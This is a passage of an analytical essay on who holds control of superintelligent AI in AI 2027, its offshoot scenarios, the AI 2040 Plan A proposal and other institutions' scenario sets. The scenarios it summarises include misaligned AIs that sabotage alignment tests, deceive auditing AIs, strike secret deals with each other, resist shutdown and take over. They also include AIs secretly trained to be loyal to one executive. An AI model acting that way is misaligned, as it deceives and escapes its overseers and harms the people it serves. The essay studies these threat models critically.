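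The first path starts with members who want power to be widely shared. If others plot against democracy, these members could alert the press or Congress. The split would keep either side from using the AIs freely, and some members might give up power rather than defend the less democratic side in public. Control could expand to Congress, which is larger and so more likely to include people who care about outsiders, and from there to the public. If some legislators tried to keep the power for themselves, their colleagues might be able to delay them until the next election.

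On the second path, ambitious members purge or overrule the others, or buy them off with small concessions. Some of these ambitious members have no moral qualms, while others did illegal or unethical things on their way up and fear that superintelligent investigators would expose them if they lost power. The AI could also find them a plan for seizing power with very little risk of failure and no violence, perhaps even one that looks democratic. They could then probably keep their power indefinitely.

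AI 2027 calls both paths plausible and gives no probabilities. Its reasoning implies that the first requires an open split among the committee's members, or at least a credible threat of one, while the second works best if they stay united. The second is also harder to reverse. A committee that has shared some of its power might still take it back, but AI 2027 describes a successful seizure as close to permanent.

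AI 2027 says the decisive struggle for power would most likely happen in 2028, because Safer-4 could foresee it and its users would act on the warning. By 2030 the Oversight Committee's members probably know whether their power is secure, even if outsiders do not. The utopian last scenes of the slowdown ending could therefore take place under either a democracy or a hidden oligarchy.

A footnote to the race ending supports this reading. AI 2027 borrows the word "Conditioners" from the writer C. S. Lewis, who used it for people with the power to shape all later generations as they please. In the race ending the Conditioners are Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart, and in the slowdown ending they are the Oversight Committee.

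### China and other states

China's AI programme is more centralised than that of the United States for most of the story. In mid-2026 the General Secretary of the Communist Party overcomes his suspicion of software companies and begins to nationalise AI research. Over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, which receives most of the country's new AI chips. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, but the theft helps only with software, and China is still short of chips. In August DeepCent's project has about 10% of the world's AI compute, half as much as OpenBrain has, and progresses half as fast.

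The General Secretary has more direct formal authority over his country's AI than the President has over OpenBrain's, but he still loses control of it in the race ending. Fearing both American superiority and misalignment, he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should pause while they are winning, and he agrees with them. China's AI then allies with Agent-5 against the humans of both countries.

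In the slowdown ending, the American pause lets DeepCent catch up by December 2027. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers war if it can't get one, but negotiations produce no agreement. The Chinese leaders suspect that their AI is misaligned, as Agent-4 was, yet they feel unable to stop and check. They order DeepCent to use a promising quick alignment method, but it fails. By June 2028 the new model, DeepCent-2, effectively controls security at their datacentres. When American diplomats offer tests for misalignment, DeepCent-2 apparently sabotages them.

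In July, DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. The American side gets most of the resources in space, DeepCent-2 gets the rest, and Safer-4 can do mostly what it likes on Earth. For a few per cent more of the resources in space, DeepCent-2 will also help overthrow the Chinese government. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a decoy peace treaty. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the suppression of pro-democracy protests. Drones then assist a bloodless coup, which the superintelligences on both sides had planned for years, and elections follow.

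The deal may limit the Oversight Committee as well. To enforce it, the AIs design a joint successor, again called Consensus-1, and chips that can run nothing else. Consensus-1's first duty is to uphold the treaty, whatever orders or retraining it later receives. Once both countries have replaced their chips, the committee should be unable to break the treaty. AI 2027 still describes the committee as holding the hard power, and doesn't reconcile the two claims.

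America's allies learn very little. OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as external release only, so the British government knows nothing about the systems it uses internally. In August 2027 the White House gives its closest intelligence partners limited access to a recent model to gain their goodwill. After the October leak, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them, but they achieve nothing. Taiwan makes more than 80% of America's AI chips but never uses this as leverage. In the slowdown ending, countries eventually join a world government with United Nations branding and "obvious U.S. control".

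### Does compute explain why America wins?

Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. *Why America Wins*, a 2025 blog post by the AI Futures Project, responds that the race depends mainly on compute. The project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and expected these shares to stay roughly the same through 2027. Taiwan makes the best chips with equipment from America and its allies, and US export controls restrict sales to China.

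The post gives America a lead of only three to six months, despite its fivefold advantage in compute. The AI Futures Project explains this by how much compute each country puts into one project. China has 15% of the world's compute and concentrates 10 percentage points of that in a national programme, while the leading American company has 15% to 20% of the world total. The American project therefore has 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one. If China concentrated all its chips, it would only match the lower end of the American range.

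The AI 2027 team considers its assumptions generous to China, since they include weak enforcement of the export controls, rapid centralisation in China and hardly any centralisation in America. In the slowdown ending, America centralises too, and its advantage grows to five to one. This lets OpenBrain pause to rebuild its AI. It loses its lead during the pause, then regains it using its American rivals' chips.

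Later data mostly support the estimate of national totals. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from the research institute Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 estimate that 72% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% went to China, including China's own chips, a ratio of about seven to one. By a narrower measure in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%.

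The narrower figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks may make up about a third of China's compute. According to Epoch AI, neither smuggling estimates nor ownership figures cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice US rules generally allowed in April 2026.

The claim that China can't soon make enough chips for itself also looks sound. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026. It estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the necessary memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. But the US could give up this advantage by exporting chips to China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself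 until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

The assumptions about concentration are less secure. Google rents out some of its chips, and Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the top AI companies, although their share may grow considerably within a few years. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If so, they have less reason to gather their chips into one national project.

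A weaker Chinese effort would strengthen the claim that America wins, but it would also make part of the plot less plausible. In both endings, people who want to keep going argue that China is close behind. If OpenBrain were a year ahead instead of two months, the committee could pause without losing its lead, and the worried researchers would have a much better chance of winning the vote.

The argument about talent also has a gap. The AI Futures Project supposes that China might eventually have two to four times as many talented researchers, but says this would barely matter because in its model even a thousandfold increase, with every new researcher as good as the best humans, speeds up progress only 25 times. If research speed followed a simple power law with exponent *a*, these figures would give 1000^*a* = 25, so *a* would be about 0.47. Four times the talent would mean 4^0.47, or about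 1.9 times the speed. This is a rough check, and the true effect is probably smaller because the thousandfold increase also includes a gain in quality. Still, it could be large enough to matter when the American project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute. The team's other point, that algorithmic secrets leak quickly between countries, is a better reason to discount talent.

The conclusion also depends heavily on timing. The AI Futures Project concedes that China will be in a strong position if AI does not begin to accelerate its own development until the 2030s, when China may have more of its own chips and will benefit from its larger energy supply. Since the team's own median dates were later than 2027, "America wins" is a much safer conclusion about the story's world than about the whole range of futures the team considered. Forthcoming work from the AI Futures Project may soften this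 concession. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which follows that work, assumes that China's share will rise only from about 11% to about 15% by 2031.

Even a correct forecast that America wins would not show who in America has control. In the race ending, the American project leads throughout, but no American controls anything by the end. The compute argument helps explain why China's leaders lose, but it can't show whether a company, a president, a committee or an AI ends up in control.

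### What everyone else can do

**Congress** issues subpoenas, approves some payments to people who have lost their jobs, and gives the opposition candidate an alternative to the committee. Its best chance of gaining authority over the AI comes after the story ends, if the committee splits.

**The courts** do little more than deter. AI 2027 dismisses them as too slow to stop OpenBrain, but a determined lawsuit by the rivals' leaders might delay the merger of the American companies, and even a few months' delay matters in the scenario. The committee also considers how judges would probably react when it decides to keep the election fair.

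**Rival companies** fail to slow OpenBrain through regulation and later trade their compute for seats on the committee. They might have more influence in a closer contest, such as the one in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026).

**Employees** achieve more than any legislator. One of them leaks the evidence against Agent-4, and their protests save the chief executive's job. They can do this because they know what is happening and because the project needs some of them for a while.

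**The public** dislikes OpenBrain from the start, and the company's net approval rating is −35% in July 2027. Public anger helps produce the vote to slow down in the slowdown ending, but the public is just as angry in the race ending and does not prevent the vote to continue. In both endings, a popular AI and rising incomes later reduce the pressure. Voters still elect the president in the slowdown ending, but he sits on a committee that they did not elect and know little about.

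The table summarises each actor's position. "Effective control" refers to the period before the endings diverge, unless it gives a later date.

| Actor | Formal authority | Effective control | Fate in the race ending | Fate in the slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's leaders | Run the company; share authority with officials from October 2027 | Strong at first, then shrinking as AIs do more of the work | Keep their titles, lose control and die | Share control through the committee |
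| The President | Commands the military and can use emergency powers over industry | Large but mostly unused until October 2027 | Backs the race and loses control | Joins the committee; his Vice President wins the election |
| Oversight Committee | Manages OpenBrain jointly from October 2027 | Can still stop the AI when it votes | Gives the AI more and more autonomy | Controls superintelligence, then keeps or surrenders its power |
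| OpenBrain's AI | None | Growing quickly by September 2027 | Takes over, together with China's AI | OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4; aligned successors serve the committee |
| Rival US companies | Own their models and datacentres | Almost none over OpenBrain | Play no further part | Lose most of their compute; their leaders join the committee |
| Congress and the courts | Can pass laws, demand testimony and hear lawsuits | Very little | Congress comes to rely on the AI's advice | May gain influence if the committee splits |
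| China's leaders | Direct the national AI programme | Lose it to their own AI by mid-2028 | Die with everyone else | Fall in the coup of about 2030 |
| US allies and other states | None over OpenBrain | None | Watch the arms race, then die | Join a world government under US control |
| The public | Votes in elections | Can only apply pressure | Enjoys a brief boom, then dies | Becomes prosperous but depends on the committee's choices |

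## What did the AI 2027 team show when it changed who wins?

*AI 2027* ends with either AI systems or a joint committee in charge. The AI Futures Project has since published three more scenarios in which similar events lead to a different division of power. A reader who saw only *AI 2027* could conclude that the team ranks those two above every other candidate. The later scenarios reuse many of the same characters and plot devices, which makes it fairly easy to see which assumptions favour which actor.

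Two of the three are by researchers who worked with the team through ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a research training programme. Alex Kastner wrote *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (October 2025), and Steven Veld wrote *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (early 2026). *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) has six authors, including everyone who wrote AI 2027 except Scott Alexander, who contributed some text.

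### A chief executive takes over behind the committee

Kastner keeps AI 2027's timeline, OpenBrain's large lead and the Oversight Committee. The main change is that alignment works, so OpenBrain's AIs end up with whatever goals their trainers intend. Kastner also assumes that nobody can confidently check what those goals are, and that the chief executive is hungry for power and takes it when he gets the chance.

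The AI Futures Project concedes that the two technical assumptions are in tension. A developer who can't tell what goals an AI has can hardly be sure that they are the right ones. The project says the combination is a fairly common view at the leading AI companies, but adds that safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic about alignment and that the assumption that alignment succeeds "might very well be false".

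In the story, OpenBrain's chief executive expects in July 2027 that the government will soon start paying attention and push him aside. In August he secretly has the company's AIs trained to serve him while they appear to follow the Spec. Few people are in a position to notice, because AIs already do most of the company's research. The President then creates the Oversight Committee, which decides by vote and takes away the chief executive's special access to the company's systems, but by then he no longer needs it. When other committee members consider seizing more power, the AI exaggerates the risks until they drop the idea.

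In early 2028 the President uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain its rivals' compute, as in the slowdown ending. The rivals' leaders distrust OpenBrain's chief executive and get permission for their own AIs to audit his. But OpenBrain's AI is far more capable than the auditors and deceives them, and the committee attributes the remaining complaints to envy. A politician close to the chief executive wins the 2028 election and makes him a special adviser. The chief executive gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him. Kastner compares him to a shogun, with the President as a powerless emperor.

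China limits his power because it has its own, weaker superintelligence. Its diplomats agree with him on how to divide Earth and space, and the two countries' presidents then meet to shake hands. According to a footnote, he might well take over the whole world if his AI were much stronger than China's and defence didn't have a large advantage over attack.

For much of Kastner's story, an outsider would see roughly the same things as in the slowdown ending. Officials join OpenBrain's management, the American AI projects merge, and the AI seems to obey the committee. The committee has similar formal authority in both stories, but it has effective control only in the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain shuts down its suspect AI and trains a replacement with the help of outside researchers. In Kastner's story, the committee inherits an AI that already serves someone else, and that AI designs its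 own successor. A committee that arrives late may therefore have to start again with a new AI to gain any real control.

The chief executive also can't tell whether an AI is loyal to him or is using him and will later turn on him, because both look the same from the outside. Kastner suggests that this uncertainty might deter some people from trying.

### What the 2% to 20% estimate covers

Assuming humanity avoids an AI takeover, the team members' guesses of the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%. These guesses cover only a single ruler, and the AI Futures Project says the probability would be higher if it included a small group seizing power together. In a footnote, the project gives no firm answer on whether a group is more likely to succeed than one person. Bringing more people into a conspiracy can leave fewer potential whistleblowers outside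 it, but a powerful AI reduces the need for human allies.

The team's highest guess for the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator is at most one in five, assuming AIs don't take over. The overall probability is lower once the possibility of an AI takeover is included. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo said that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on humans.

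The probability of a takeover by a chief executive also depends on how hard alignment is. If only a slowdown coordinated by the government can solve alignment, the AI Futures Project thinks such a takeover is less likely, because officials would be watching what happens inside the company. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 is set in roughly that situation. A committee ends up in charge partly because alignment is hard, so the ending is weak evidence about who would rule if alignment were easy.

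In the closing notes, Kastner names the American and Chinese heads of state and small groups as other plausible usurpers, but doesn't rank them. Kastner also argues that a sufficiently concerned government should be able to stop insiders from making AIs personally loyal to them, and that doing so would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. If so, the estimates depend heavily on whether governments become concerned enough in time.

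In the story's introduction, the team also calls the extreme consolidation of power in the committee a "less-than-desirable" part of AI 2027's slowdown ending.

The fear of a company head with too much power is older than these scenarios. The AI Futures Project quotes an email from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid "an AGI dictatorship". He objected to a corporate structure that would let the email's recipient become a dictator if he chose to.

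### Three close rivals, and a President who picks the winner

Veld's story changes two main assumptions of AI 2027. OpenBrain leads two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by only a month, and its misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists when humans try to shut it down. Veld keeps the same dates but also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important. Closer competition alone therefore does not explain the different outcome.

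The three companies need customers and investment, so they release powerful AI earlier than OpenBrain does in AI 2027. Unemployment rises sharply, and an error by a NeuroMorph model kills four hospital patients. The public is furious, and Congress requires the companies to hand over their models for national security tests and pays for safety research, which is more than it does in either ending of AI 2027.

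When a leaked memo suggests that Agent-4 is misaligned, the President orders it and Elaris's AI, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned, but Agent-4 is cleverer and casts enough doubt on the results to leave human scientists unsure. The President has Agent-4 shut down anyway. NeuroMorph has merged into Elaris, and the President must decide which of Elaris and OpenBrain should absorb the other. Elara-3 looks more trustworthy, so he uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. A new Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders makes the decisions that matter for national security. America's closest allies later get seats on the committee and can vote on a few of the most important questions.

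Agent-4 has meanwhile let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and formed an alliance with DeepCent's AI, Deep-2, which is also misaligned. Agent-4 then publishes its own weights and offers its help to dozens of governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse American inspections and start using Agent-4. The two AIs gain influence over weapons in several countries. But they estimate their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, and they expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon because the United States has so much compute.

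They therefore offer Elara-3 a deal, and the White House accepts it. The AI Futures Project gives the final division of space as follows:

- Deep-2 gets 50%.
- Agent-4 gets 25%.
- Elara-3 gets 25%, which it looks after for the United States and its allies.

The three AIs design a new one, Consensus-1, to enforce the division. Other governments hear only about a public arms control treaty. Elara-3's side gets Earth because the misaligned AIs care little about it. The Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian governments fall, and countries join a world government led by the United States. Humans do well on Earth but permanently lose three-quarters of the resources in space. Whether America or the misaligned AIs win depends on whether one counts only governments or counts resources.

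### How much does closer competition change?

Veld thinks a close race makes the companies less willing to slow down. However, releasing powerful AI early probably reduces both misalignment risk and the concentration of power, because people outside the companies learn what AI can do. Having more leading companies also raises both the chance that at least one builds an aligned AI and the chance that at least one builds a misaligned AI.

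To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each company has a 20% chance of aligning its AI, independently of the others. Going from one company to three raises the chance of at least one aligned AI from 20% to about 49% (1 − 0.8³), and the chance of at least one misaligned AI from 80% to about 99% (1 − 0.2³). A world with several companies is therefore much more likely to contain both kinds. That makes bargaining between them possible, though it doesn't determine who gets the better terms. In practice the companies use similar methods, so their successes and failures would probably be correlated and the effect would be smaller.

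Veld considers the events of the story the most likely, given its premises. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose them and broadly agree that they are at least plausible, but Veld says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, which is partly why Elaris succeeds. Veld also found it hard to say whether the deal would hold or collapse into a world war, and wrote the version where it holds largely because that was easier to model. The exact shares are therefore weak evidence of what anyone expects.

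Kokotajlo said in comments published with the story that the sudden upheaval followed by a grand treaty was a bit too fast and too optimistic. But he took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the team's tabletop exercises. He said the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a third world war.

Kokotajlo made a more important concession about AI 2027 itself. He wrote that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in the slowdown ending when humans decide to shut it down, whereas a real system like it would probably find some way to resist. The committee's control in that ending depends on the shutdown succeeding. If that is less plausible than the story suggests, so is the committee's victory, and it is more likely that the AI keeps at least some power.

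Veld was surprised that a story with such a different middle ended so much like the slowdown ending. Two earlier versions, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it protected the interests of many nations, had run into problems. This could mean that AIs of similar strength would tend to settle on a deal that a new AI enforces. But Veld took Consensus-1 from AI 2027 and acknowledged that the resemblance might come from a lack of imagination.

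### How *AI 2040* describes the default

The introduction to *AI 2040* sums up AI 2027 as a prediction that the race would lead to "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". This is starker than the original because it omits the path on which the committee's members return control to Congress and the public. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, similarly shortens AI 2027's outcome to "oligarchy or extinction". The team may have become more pessimistic, or it may have wanted a clear contrast with its own proposal. Either way, the summary is better evidence of the team's view in 2026 than of what AI 2027 says.

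The introduction states the worry behind Kastner's story more generally, warning that a tiny group or a single individual would control the only army of superintelligences for some months. The AI Futures Project expects those AIs to offer their controllers various options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. The project's best guess is that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand this and carry on anyway, perhaps because each trusts himself more than his rivals or China's leader, Xi Jinping.

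The same introduction says the winner of the race probably won't have much of a lead. That fits with the "army" claim only if a lead of a few months is enough to make the winner unassailable. The team believes a few months could be enough because it expects AI to improve extremely fast at that stage. A reader who expects slower progress has less reason to fear a brief monopoly.

The introduction leaves open which human would end up in control, and Kokotajlo does not claim to know. He told 80,000 Hours that companies are nominally in control today and that their leaders and the US government are beginning to struggle for it. He expects power to become extremely concentrated whichever side wins, because AIs that advise millions of voters could quietly tilt elections, a few companies could take over most of the world's paid work, and robot armies could eventually make a coup possible without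 human soldiers.

### Five plans and who would hold control under them

In *AI 2040*, the American government has five broad options after the 2028 election. Kokotajlo described them to 80,000 Hours but did not say who would be in control under each one, so the last column of the table is inferred from his remarks about misaligned AI and concentrated power.

| Plan | What the United States does | Who would probably hold control |
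|---|---|---|
| D ("do nothing" or "default") | Lets companies automate AI research as fast as they can, and helps them put AIs in charge of weapons and factories | The AIs, if they are misaligned; otherwise the leaders of one to three companies, or a president |
| C ("burn the lead") | Runs the same race with modest safety rules that cost at most a few months | The same candidates as under D, with slightly more say for American regulators |
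| B | Adds efforts to hold back China's AI, possibly including sabotage | The same candidates, with a larger role for American security officials |
| A | Makes a verified deal with China to develop AI slowly and openly | Many companies, under governments that watch one another; AIs take over some functions around 2040 |
| S ("shut it all down") | Stops the creation of new AIs but allows people to use existing ones | Today's governments and companies, for as long as the ban lasts |

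Plans B, C and D can all begin with negotiations. In the team's short scenarios for them, the talks fail because the United States won't let China verify US compliance. The plans differ mainly in how fast AI develops and how openly the two countries fight, and much less in who would command an aligned superintelligence.

Kokotajlo says power would be less concentrated under Plan A than under any other plan, though not necessarily less concentrated than it is today. This seems to conflict with Plan S, which would leave much of today's distribution of power in place if it lasted. The claim makes more sense if Plan S fails, and Kokotajlo fears that a new president could abandon the shutdown and restart the race before anyone had solved the underlying problems.

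The authors' guesses at the probability that governments will adopt Plan A, "or something like it", range from about 5% to 20%, so every author thinks some other path is much more likely. If governments did adopt such a plan, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at something like 15%, although the authors' individual answers vary. Together, these figures imply a chance of very roughly 4% to 17% that governments adopt such a plan and avoid total catastrophe.

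These odds are hard to compare with those for a chief executive's dictatorship. Only the dictatorship guesses assume that there is no AI takeover, and the two sets were made at different times by partly different people. The team may also have defined "something like" Plan A much more broadly than it defined a dictator.

The plans have also received unequal attention. Larsen (2026) noted in *Plan A*, a blog post about further research, that nobody had publicly worked through any other proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth. He wants many competing scenarios, both predictions and recommendations. Until they exist, Plan A has the advantage of a scenario that already deals with many of the difficulties.

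### How would Plan A spread control?

The deal delays superintelligence by about ten years, mainly by banning the rapid automation of AI research. In the mid-2030s, AI development pauses at the level of the best human experts. The pause gives other companies time to catch up, and three further measures are supposed to stop anyone from pulling ahead again.

**Research transparency** means that companies publish what happens in the datacentres where they train their most powerful AIs, including the training methods and the goals they try to instil. Customers' conversations stay private, and the trained models stay secured so that terrorists can't strip out their safeguards. If a chief executive wanted to make an AI secretly loyal, rival companies, academics and the public would have a chance to spot the evidence. Kokotajlo compares this with ingredient labels, which don't guarantee that food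 is healthy but mean that customers no longer have to take the manufacturer's word for it.

Kokotajlo argues that the information has to be public because, if only the government were told, a president could still secretly order that the AIs be loyal to him in a constitutional crisis. If full openness proves politically impossible, Kokotajlo would settle for independent auditors, but they would be easier to corrupt and would have less information to work with.

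Many companies in several countries reach a similar level of AI capability because they can read one another's methods and nobody is allowed to race ahead. If one company's AI has a hidden bias, customers can switch to another. Kokotajlo recognises that several owners could still form an oligarchy, perhaps of "a dozen CEOs and three presidents", so he wants transparency as well as competition.

**Reversible compute** is meant to limit the danger if someone breaks the agreement. The world will have far more chips in 2035 than in 2029, so a race that restarted then would go even faster. If either side broke the agreement under Plan A, the two sides would destroy the compute they had added since the deal. They might hold switches that disable each other's new datacentres, or build the datacentres in third countries where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone, such as American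 ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It would discourage either government from using the years of cooperation to prepare a bid for dominance.

These measures spread control to different groups. Transparency helps anyone who can understand the published research, and competition helps customers and smaller countries. Reversible compute mainly gives the United States and China leverage over each other. It also preserves much of the American advantage, because the United States gives up its lead in research methods but keeps more compute than China.

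Plan A also tries to protect ordinary people with income and advice. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, so workers can no longer pressure a government by threatening to strike or leave. According to Astral Codex Ten, a "citizen's dividend" grows from $25,000 a year per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for extreme deflation. Voters also have honest AI advisers that can warn them if someone tries to take away their power. Both help, but people would depend heavily on whoever ran the dividend and on the quality of the AIs.

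### What do the AIs receive around 2040?

In Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A, humans hand over the "sovereignty layer" of government once everyone is very confident that the AIs are aligned. The AIs get the final say over a few things that could destroy the world or the agreement, such as nuclear weapons. Humans keep the "policy layer", so the American president and China's leader still make day-to-day decisions. If someone attempts a coup and tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles refuses. Alexander stresses that this account is his own opinion and that the AI Futures Project has not endorsed it.

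This is not an AI takeover as long as humans still determine policy. But an AI that can overrule a president on the use of nuclear weapons effectively controls those weapons, and humans might be unable to regain control. They would then keep their control over policy only as long as the AIs were willing to respect it. So even the team's preferred future ends with AIs in control of something essential. It differs from the race ending mainly in that humans choose the handover after a decade of research and can postpone it if they still don't trust the AIs.

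Alexander also expects each country to give its AIs its own values, or leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs would then settle their conflicts through economic bargaining that humans couldn't follow. AIs also bargain with each other in both endings of AI 2027 and in Veld's story. Under Plan A, though, the AIs should all be aligned with someone, so every side in the bargaining would represent human interests.

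### Would the deal entrench dictators or a two-power cartel?

Plan A spreads the technology much more widely than the power to make the rules. In Alexander's account, the United States and China agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together. Other countries later join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They get access to the AIs, datacentres and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Alexander says their participation isn't strictly necessary, because they can't do much with AI by themselves. A company in India or Brazil might therefore have an excellent AI while its government has almost no say over what the company can build next.

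Dictators could benefit as well. In the slowdown ending and in Veld's story, the Chinese Communist Party loses power after its own AI betrays it. Under Plan A, AI development is slow enough to avoid this, and China's leader is still in office when the AIs take over the sovereignty layer. If the AIs then block coups, they may also protect an unelected government from people who want to remove it. Publishing research does less to restrain such a government, since citizens who find evidence of abuse can't vote it out.

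Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo in an interview whether full transparency would be enough if an American president wanted to become a dictator. "I don't think it's enough," he replied. He regards transparency and competition as the most important measures to get right first, and suggests adding others, such as limits on extremely persuasive AI systems. He defends this approach mainly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. In a secret race, a few companies or one country could gain an overwhelming lead and would have a strong incentive to use it before their rivals caught up.

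The comparison gives people who would otherwise accept the race a reason not to, but it is less convincing to someone who would prefer Plan S, or a version of Plan A with more power for other countries. Kokotajlo himself thinks someone might find a better version. He points out that the American and Chinese governments could negotiate further protections once the basic deal was in place. But they would be negotiating limits on their own power.

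The online critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises Plan A's openness about how AIs are trained but objects that the plan has no decision procedures. Plan A gives much detail on how each government can see what the other is doing, and far less on what happens when they disagree. If one wants to raise the capability ceiling and the other doesn't, and no rule settles the dispute, the government more willing to let the deal collapse has more leverage.

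In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that dealing with something so big often has real downsides, but warns against equating such measures with authoritarianism. Plan A avoids a single world regulator by having each country regulate its own companies. That makes a worldwide dictatorship less likely, but it doesn't prevent the two strongest governments from colluding, or either of them from oppressing its own people.

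A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that the plan in *AI 2040* leaves out a government takeover of the companies, and doubted that a government which considered superintelligence so dangerous would leave it with private companies. In the slowdown ending and in both offshoots, the President does force the companies to combine. *AI 2040* can avoid this because it assumes that the government follows its authors' advice, but a real president who had accepted the dangers might well prefer to keep the AI for himself.

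### Which parts of the inferred ranking survive?

A reader of *AI 2027* alone might rank the AI as most likely to end up in control, followed by the Oversight Committee, with a lone chief executive, China's leaders, Congress and the public far behind. The AI's first place is the best-supported part of this ranking. Kokotajlo thinks AI is more likely than not to end up in control under current conditions, the introduction to *AI 2040* says humans probably won't keep effective control if the race continues, and the team now doubts that Agent-4 would let humans shut it down.

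Second place is much less certain. A committee appears in both of the later stories about 2027, but Kastner turns it into a front for one man, and both writers took much of their plot from AI 2027. The team's direct statements support the weaker conclusion that very few people will hold most of the power if alignment works and the race continues. They don't show whether those people are more likely to be executives, officials or a mix of both.

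The President seems to matter more than a list of final winners would suggest. In the slowdown ending and in both offshoots, he decides which company gets most of the country's AI compute, and in *AI 2040* a president makes the deal with China. But a president can choose who builds the AI without controlling it. In Kastner's story, the President uses his authority to strengthen a chief executive who has already taken control.

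Whether China's leaders lose power depends on the race. They lose it in both endings of AI 2027 and in Veld's story, but keep a share of it in Kastner's and under Plan A. Congress and America's allies gain some influence in Veld's story, after a visible disaster and an international crisis. The public does best under Plan A, but Plan A puts its own chances at about one in five at most.

All these scenarios come from one small team and its collaborators, who share many assumptions about how fast AI will improve and how much compute matters. So agreement between the scenarios is much weaker evidence than agreement with writers who started from different assumptions.

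## Whom do other authors' scenarios put in control?

Writers outside the *AI 2027* team have put governments, companies, rival blocs and AIs in control of advanced AI. The US government takes charge in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), and AI takes over in Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025). Each follows one line of events, so its author had to choose who ends up in control. Institutions more often publish several scenarios, and a different actor can be in control in each.

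Three recent publications each present more than one scenario. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios with two endings each, which CFG developed from nine yes-or-no questions. CFG wants policymakers to test their plans against all of them. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five scenarios for a similar purpose. AI Pathways, from the Foresight Institute, has two scenarios, intended to widen the range of futures that people discuss.

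### How does a set of scenarios treat control?

The Government Office for Science built its original 2023 scenarios from five uncertainties about AI, each with two extremes. It removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which reduced the number from 32 to 13, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 update has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. One of them, "distribution and model access", covers how many companies and countries develop the most powerful AI and how easily everyone else can use it. The Centre for Future Generations has a similar axis, which runs from a single dominant developer to several competing ones.

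An author writing a single story has to settle all these questions at once. With a set of scenarios, readers can see what might follow if development were concentrated or if it were not, but they don't learn which to expect. The British office treats likelihoods as outside its scope. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning them but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously and think about the decisions leading to it.

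Without probabilities for the scenarios, readers cannot work out how likely an actor is to gain control. Suppose two readers accept the centre's five scenarios as the only possibilities and think the two endings of each are equally likely. AIs overthrow human leaders in only one of the ten endings, which belongs to the Take-off scenario. Without contradicting anything in the set, one reader could give Take-off a 10% chance and the other 50%, so the first would put the chance of an AI overthrow at 5% and the second at 25%.

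The axes also reveal less about control than they seem to. One of the centre's nine questions is whether any developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. The answer is yes whether that developer is a private company, a government project or an international consortium, so it shows how concentrated development is but not who is in charge. When the writers turned a combination of answers into a story, they still had to choose who was in charge, as anyone writing a single scenario does.

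The British scores have a similar limitation. A scenario in which two companies dominate scores 1 for distribution, the most concentrated score possible. Take-Off, in which one American partnership holds "extreme power", scores 2. The office doesn't explain the difference, but the reason may be that in Take-Off China is close behind and the public can buy fairly recent systems at affordable prices. But buying access to an AI isn't the same as controlling it. A separate axis, called security, covers whether the AI obeys anyone at all.

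### A few companies

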